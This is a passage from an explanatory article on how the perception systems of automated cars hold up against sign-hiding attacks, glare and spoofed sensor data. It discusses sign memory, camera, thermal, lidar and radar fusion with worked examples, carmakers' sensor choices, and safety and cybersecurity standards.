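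Wang, Xie and colleagues repeated the three hiding methods outdoors on the public detectors for which their inventors had designed them, and measured success in 5-metre steps up to 30 metres. They then converted the results with a version of the first formula, averaged over driving speeds of 40 to 56 km/h and a range of storage times:

| Method | Average share of images with the sign hidden | Estimated chance of hiding it from a car with memory |
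|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

FTE hid the sign in 88.9% of images within 5 metres but in only 3.1% at 15 to 20 metres. A car with sign memory would have stored the sign long before it got close enough for FTE to work. The infrared patterns that hid a stop sign at 6 metres but not at 4, 5 or 7 metres should fail against such a car for the same reason.

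The formulas assume that success in one stretch is independent of success in the next. That is doubtful, because a detector that misses a sign at 25 metres in poor light may well miss it at 20 metres too. If the failures always coincided, a detector with a 50% failure rate in each stretch would miss the sign throughout 50% of approaches, not 3%. The true figure is probably between the two.

Memory can't fully explain why the production cars did so well, either. Car 1 had no lasting memory and still withstood all six combinations, while the only car that failed did have lasting memory. Differences between the cars' own detectors and the public ones must also matter.

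Memory makes a false sign more harmful. The researchers also tested a second method from the SIB study, which creates false signs instead of hiding real ones. On unfamiliar detectors, they estimated a success rate of 64.2% against a car with memory, compared with 12.4% for hiding. A car might therefore keep a false speed limit in memory after a digital billboard stops showing it. Designers could require more evidence before the car stores a sign, but the car would then also take longer to read real signs.

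Most of the infrared experiments made the software misread signs. If the software keeps its first reading of a sign, the interference has to work at long range, where the light is weakest. If it replaces earlier readings with the latest one, interference close to the sign is enough. Nobody appears to have tested which rule production cars follow.

### Maps and the planner's response

Maps did not affect the four cars' results, because the signs were on the roof of a car park for an afternoon and appeared on no map. Wang, Xie and colleagues found no evidence in manuals or on websites that sign reading uses anything but a camera in 12 of the 13 leading US brands that offer it.

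Driverless cars rely more on maps. The Robot Report describes how Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, combines sensor data with a detailed map of the road network. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the map as an additional input, especially helpful in poor visibility. Stopping takes only a few seconds, so a car should usually stop if either the map or the camera shows a stop sign. The map is most useful against errors that would make the car go faster.

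Whether an error that survives these checks causes a crash depends partly on when it reaches the planner. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 34 metres to stop, assuming a 1-second reaction and moderate braking. If glare hides a pedestrian for two seconds, starting 100 metres away, the car still has 72 metres left when the pedestrian reappears and can stop easily. If the same two seconds of glare start 45 metres away, only 17 metres remain, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 46 km/h. A false pedestrian matters only if the planner predicts that it will enter the car's path.

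The planner can also start slowing the car before the software has identified an object. Suppose the software needs another 1.5 seconds to determine whether a faint shape is a person. If the car holds 50 km/h during that time and then brakes moderately, it travels 41 metres before stopping. If it slows at 2 metres per second squared during the wait and then brakes just as moderately, it travels 31 metres. If the shape turns out to be a reflection, the gentle slowing will have disturbed the passengers much less than an emergency stop, although a car that slowed for every reflection would annoy the drivers behind.

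Waymo adds a separate safety system that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it. This system can catch a bad plan based on a correct description of the scene. Whether it can catch a plan based on a wrong image depends on where it gets its information, which Waymo doesn't explain. If it used the same list of objects as the planner, it would approve a path through a pedestrian who was missing from the list.

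### Combining two cameras

Sensor fusion can happen early or late. In early fusion, a network receives data from several sensors together and learns how to combine it. The sensors must line up precisely, since an error of half a degree shifts one image against the other by 44 centimetres at 50 metres, nearly the width of a person. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector that draws boxes around objects, and software matches boxes from different sensors when they overlap enough. Late fusion is easier to analyse because each sensor produces a separate result.

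Suppose a colour camera misses 10% of pedestrians and a thermal camera misses 5%. In scenes without a pedestrian, the colour camera raises a false alarm 2% of the time and the thermal camera 3%. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two cameras' errors are independent.

If the car accepts a pedestrian that either camera reports, it misses one only when both cameras do:

missed pedestrians = 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%

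false alarms = 1 − (0.98 × 0.97) = 4.9%

If it requires both cameras to agree, the result is the reverse:

missed pedestrians = 1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 14.5%

false alarms = 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.06%

Neither rule is better in every respect, and interference with a single camera exposes the weakness of each:

| Situation | Error | Accept either camera | Require both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | Missed pedestrian | 0.5% | 14.5% |
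| No interference | False alarm | 4.9% | 0.06% |
| Colour camera blinded | Missed pedestrian | 5% | 100% |
| Thermal camera blinded | Missed pedestrian | 10% | 100% |
| False person in colour image | False alarm | 100% | 3% |
| False person in thermal image | False alarm | 100% | 2% |

A car that accepts a pedestrian detection from either camera can still detect people when one camera is blinded, but it will also accept any convincing false image of a person. Requiring both cameras to agree rejects most false images, but then blinding one camera stops the car from detecting pedestrians. A car that requires agreement therefore also has to recognise when a camera has stopped working properly and change the rule.

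The 0.5% figure holds only if the two cameras' misses are independent. If the colour camera also missed every pedestrian that the thermal camera missed, for instance because a parked van hid them from both, accepting a detection from either camera would still leave 5% undetected, ten times as many. Two cameras of the same kind side by side share most of their weaknesses, so a second colour camera adds much less protection against low sun than multiplying the miss rates would suggest.

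### Why darkness weakens the cross-check

Most fusion software weighs the evidence instead of applying a fixed rule. One way to do this uses odds, the chance that a person is there divided by the chance that nobody is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this report if a person is there / chance of this report if nobody is)

The software multiplies by one such ratio for each camera. Suppose that the chance of a person standing at a certain spot is 1% before either camera reports. Suppose also that in the dark the colour camera misses 70% of pedestrians instead of 10%, while all the other rates stay the same. The chance that a person is really there then becomes:

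| Cameras reporting a person | By day | In the dark |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 94% | 83% |
| Colour only | 2% | 1% |
| Thermal only | 3% | 19% |

When a figure appears only in the thermal image, an empty colour image is strong evidence by day that no one is there. It is weak evidence in the dark, because the colour camera would probably have missed a real person too. The software therefore correctly gives the thermal camera about six times as much weight in the dark. However, a false thermal figure gets the same extra weight, and the usual false-alarm rate of 3% no longer applies when a heat source has produced the figure.

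Going back to a strict rule that requires both cameras to detect a pedestrian would miss 71.5% of pedestrians in the dark. Aaryan and Zhou warn that if simple fusion relies on thermal detections alone when the colour image is dark, a false heat source can dominate the result. In the heat-lamp experiments above, the pedestrian score still fell by 45% with colour images fused in.

### What radar and lidar add

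A third sensor helps most when it measures something the two cameras don't. Suppose a lidar misses 8% of pedestrians and raises false alarms in 4% of cases, and the car accepts a detection only when at least two of the three sensors report a person. In the dark, the car would miss 8.9% of pedestrians, compared with 71.5% if both cameras had to agree. When the thermal image contains a false figure, the lidar or the visible-light camera would also report a person only 5.9% of the time.

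Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark, and it measures shape directly. If an image of a pedestrian is projected onto the road, lidar still measures a flat road, and insulated clothing doesn't hide a person's outline from it. Its main limit is detail. With beams 0.1 degrees apart, it gets only about 30 points from a standing adult 100 metres away. Fog and smoke also scatter its pulses.

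Radar works in fog and glare and measures speed from the change in the echo's frequency. For a typical car radar with a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres, a pedestrian walking towards the car at 1.4 metres per second raises the frequency by about 720 hertz, while a picture on a wall produces no such change.

A simple radar with a resolution of 2 degrees can't distinguish objects 3.5 metres apart at 100 metres, so the car may be unable to determine which lane an echo comes from. Bridges, signs and barriers return strong echoes, and many driver-assistance systems therefore give stationary objects little weight. This may partly explain why radar didn't prevent the Tesla crashes into parked emergency vehicles, a question Feldman and colleagues raised. Newer imaging radars can distinguish objects that are closer together.

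Neither lidar nor radar can check the colour of a traffic light. Lidar can find a sign by its bright reflection, but usually can't read what is printed on it. The two sensors therefore give little protection against the errors that the experiments with signs and signals produced.

Interference can also mislead the fusion software that reconciles data from different sensors. Khan, Islam and Hasan found that most studies still examine one sensor at a time and few test this software. They simulated infrared light aimed at a camera together with false lidar signals, and produced false objects that checks on a single sensor didn't catch. The test shows that agreement between two sensors doesn't prove an object is real, but because it was purely digital, it doesn't show how hard it would be to deceive both on a road.

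### What carmakers have chosen

For nearly two decades, developers of automated cars agreed that safety required several kinds of sensor, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*. Tesla broke with this in 2016, betting that cameras and computing power would eventually be enough. The main choices now are:

| Company | Sensors | Main reason reported |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Visible-light cameras | Fusion adds complexity |
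| Waymo | Visible-light cameras, lidar, radar | Each covers the others' weaknesses |
| Zoox | Visible-light cameras, lidar, radar, thermal cameras | Extra information is useful if fusion is good |
| Didi (R2) | 33 sensors, including cameras, lidar and a thermal camera | People in the dark and in bad weather |

*Zoox gets more different with thermal cameras*, an industry commentary from Brad Ideas, gives Tesla's reason second-hand: Tesla regards the fusion of several sensors as a drawback and has removed ultrasonic sensors as well as radar. The worked example gives this argument some support, since accepting a detection from either of two cameras raises false alarms from 2 or 3% to almost 5%. Someone also has to design, test and maintain the rule that settles disagreements between the cameras. But a car with only colour cameras has no other kind of sensor to use when low sun affects them all,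 which is the situation NHTSA is investigating.

By contrast, Waymo's current system combines 13 cameras with 4 lidars and 6 radars, with overlapping views up to 500 metres away (Waymo, 2024). The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break* reports that this is 42% fewer sensors than on the previous generation, which had 29 cameras. The new cameras have 17 megapixels each. Waymo (2026) says they keep detail in deep shadow under the direct glare of main beams or emergency lights, built-in systems clean them, and lidar and radar take over where a camera's view is limited. It gives no measured figures for glare.

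The car also has microphones that detect sirens and estimate their direction, often before the emergency vehicle is in view. Flare can't affect a microphone, so a detected siren is evidence of an emergency vehicle that doesn't depend on the cameras. The microphones don't help when an emergency vehicle is parked with its lights flashing and its siren off.

Waymo argues that its more than 200 million driverless miles have settled the debate by showing that safe driving at scale needs more than cameras. Those miles show what a car with mixed sensors can do, but they can't show that cameras alone would fail, because Waymo didn't drive them with cameras alone. A better test would run the same software on the same recordings with the lidar and radar data removed, and count the hazards the software missed.

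Zoox puts identical groups of sensors at the vehicle's four corners. According to Driving Vision News' *Zoox Details 360° Vision System for Robotaxis* (2026), each group covers 270 degrees, so at least two groups cover any given area around the vehicle. This overlap protects against a dirty lens, a broken sensor or glare that reaches only one corner. It protects less well against fog, which affects all four corners.

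Not every source lists thermal cameras among the sensors on Zoox's robotaxi. The supplier confirmed them when Zoox first showed the vehicle (Clayton, in *FLIR to Provide Thermal Imaging Cameras for Zoox Robotaxi*), and Scale AI's *How Zoox Builds Autonomous Vehicles From the Wheels Up*, an account from inside Zoox, includes long-wave infrared among the sensors. But Zoox's brochure *The robotaxi designed around you* (2025) mentions only cameras, radars and lidars, as does Driving Vision News. The Next Web (2026) lists infrared sensors on the updated vehicle without giving their wavelength. The shorter lists may simply omit the thermal cameras.

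According to Brad Ideas, Zoox co-founder Jesse Levinson reasons that a robotaxi faces less cost pressure than a car for private buyers, so it should carry any sensor that gives an advantage, even an occasional one. The commentary notes the irony that thermal cameras are most useful in the dark, yet Zoox doesn't plan to drive much on rural highways, where Donà and colleagues found the greatest benefit.

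Didi's reason comes from its own tests in Yizhuang, a district of Beijing, where a drunk person was lying beside a dimly lit road. Zhang Bo, who heads Didi's autonomous driving company, says in Gasgoo's article that the cameras missed the person and the lidar returned only a few ambiguous points, but the thermal camera detected the heat at 100 metres and the car slowed down. The lidar result is plausible, since a person lying down is only about 30 centimetres high, and at 100 metres only about two rows of beams spaced 0.1 degrees apart would hit them. One case doesn't show how often the thermal camera detects a person the other sensors miss, or how often it makes the car slow down unnecessarily, for example for a warm manhole cover.

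Raytron, the maker, also says the camera detects people up to 300 metres away. By the lens formula given earlier, a standing adult at that distance would span 20 pixels with a 40-millimetre lens, which has a view only 11 degrees wide, and fewer pixels with a wider view. The camera also uses shutterless correction, which left false human figures in the heat-lamp experiments. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether this model has that weakness.

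More sensors don't guarantee a good decision. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox vehicle drove into heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene, then braked hard and tried to steer away before it stopped. It reversed out with remote guidance, and nobody was hurt. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), filed with NHTSA, covers 105 vehicles and describes the defect as software that may not detect and respond to heavy smoke. Radar could have found solid objects behind the smoke, but the car also needed to recognise the smoke as a reason to stay out. Similarly, Weißenberg (2026) argues in *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion* that neither Tesla's cameras nor its rivals' mixed sensors reliably recognise unusual scenes.

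### What the standards require

FMVSS 127 sets pass-or-fail track tests for cars. Three international documents that cover sensor limits and interference instead regulate the manufacturer's process.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation, such as a camera facing low sun. The maker has to identify the conditions that can trigger dangerous behaviour, reduce the risk by improving the system or restricting where it operates, test both known and unforeseen scenarios, and keep watching for new problems once the cars are in use. The standard would cover accidental dazzle from another car's infrared lamp, but it excludes deliberate attacks, such as someone aiming the same light at a camera on purpose.

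ISO/SAE 21434 deals with attacks. It requires the maker to rate each threat by harm and feasibility, decide whether to remove, reduce, share or accept the risk, and repeat this process throughout the vehicle's life. The standard doesn't prescribe particular remedies, so a maker may fit an infrared-cut filter, rely on a second sensor or argue that the risk is small enough to accept. Aaryan and Zhou list threat analysis ready for use with such standards as an open problem for thermal cameras.

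Both ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. UN Regulation 155 is binding in the countries that apply it. These include the countries of the European Union, where it has covered all new cars since July 2024, but not the United States. Under the regulation, a carmaker needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, showing that it manages cybersecurity properly, and separate approval for each vehicle type. It must also monitor attacks and report on them at least once a year. The regulation's list of threats includes manipulation of the information a sensor collects, but the example it gives is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. It sets no limit on how often a projected figure or an infrared lamp may deceive a camera.
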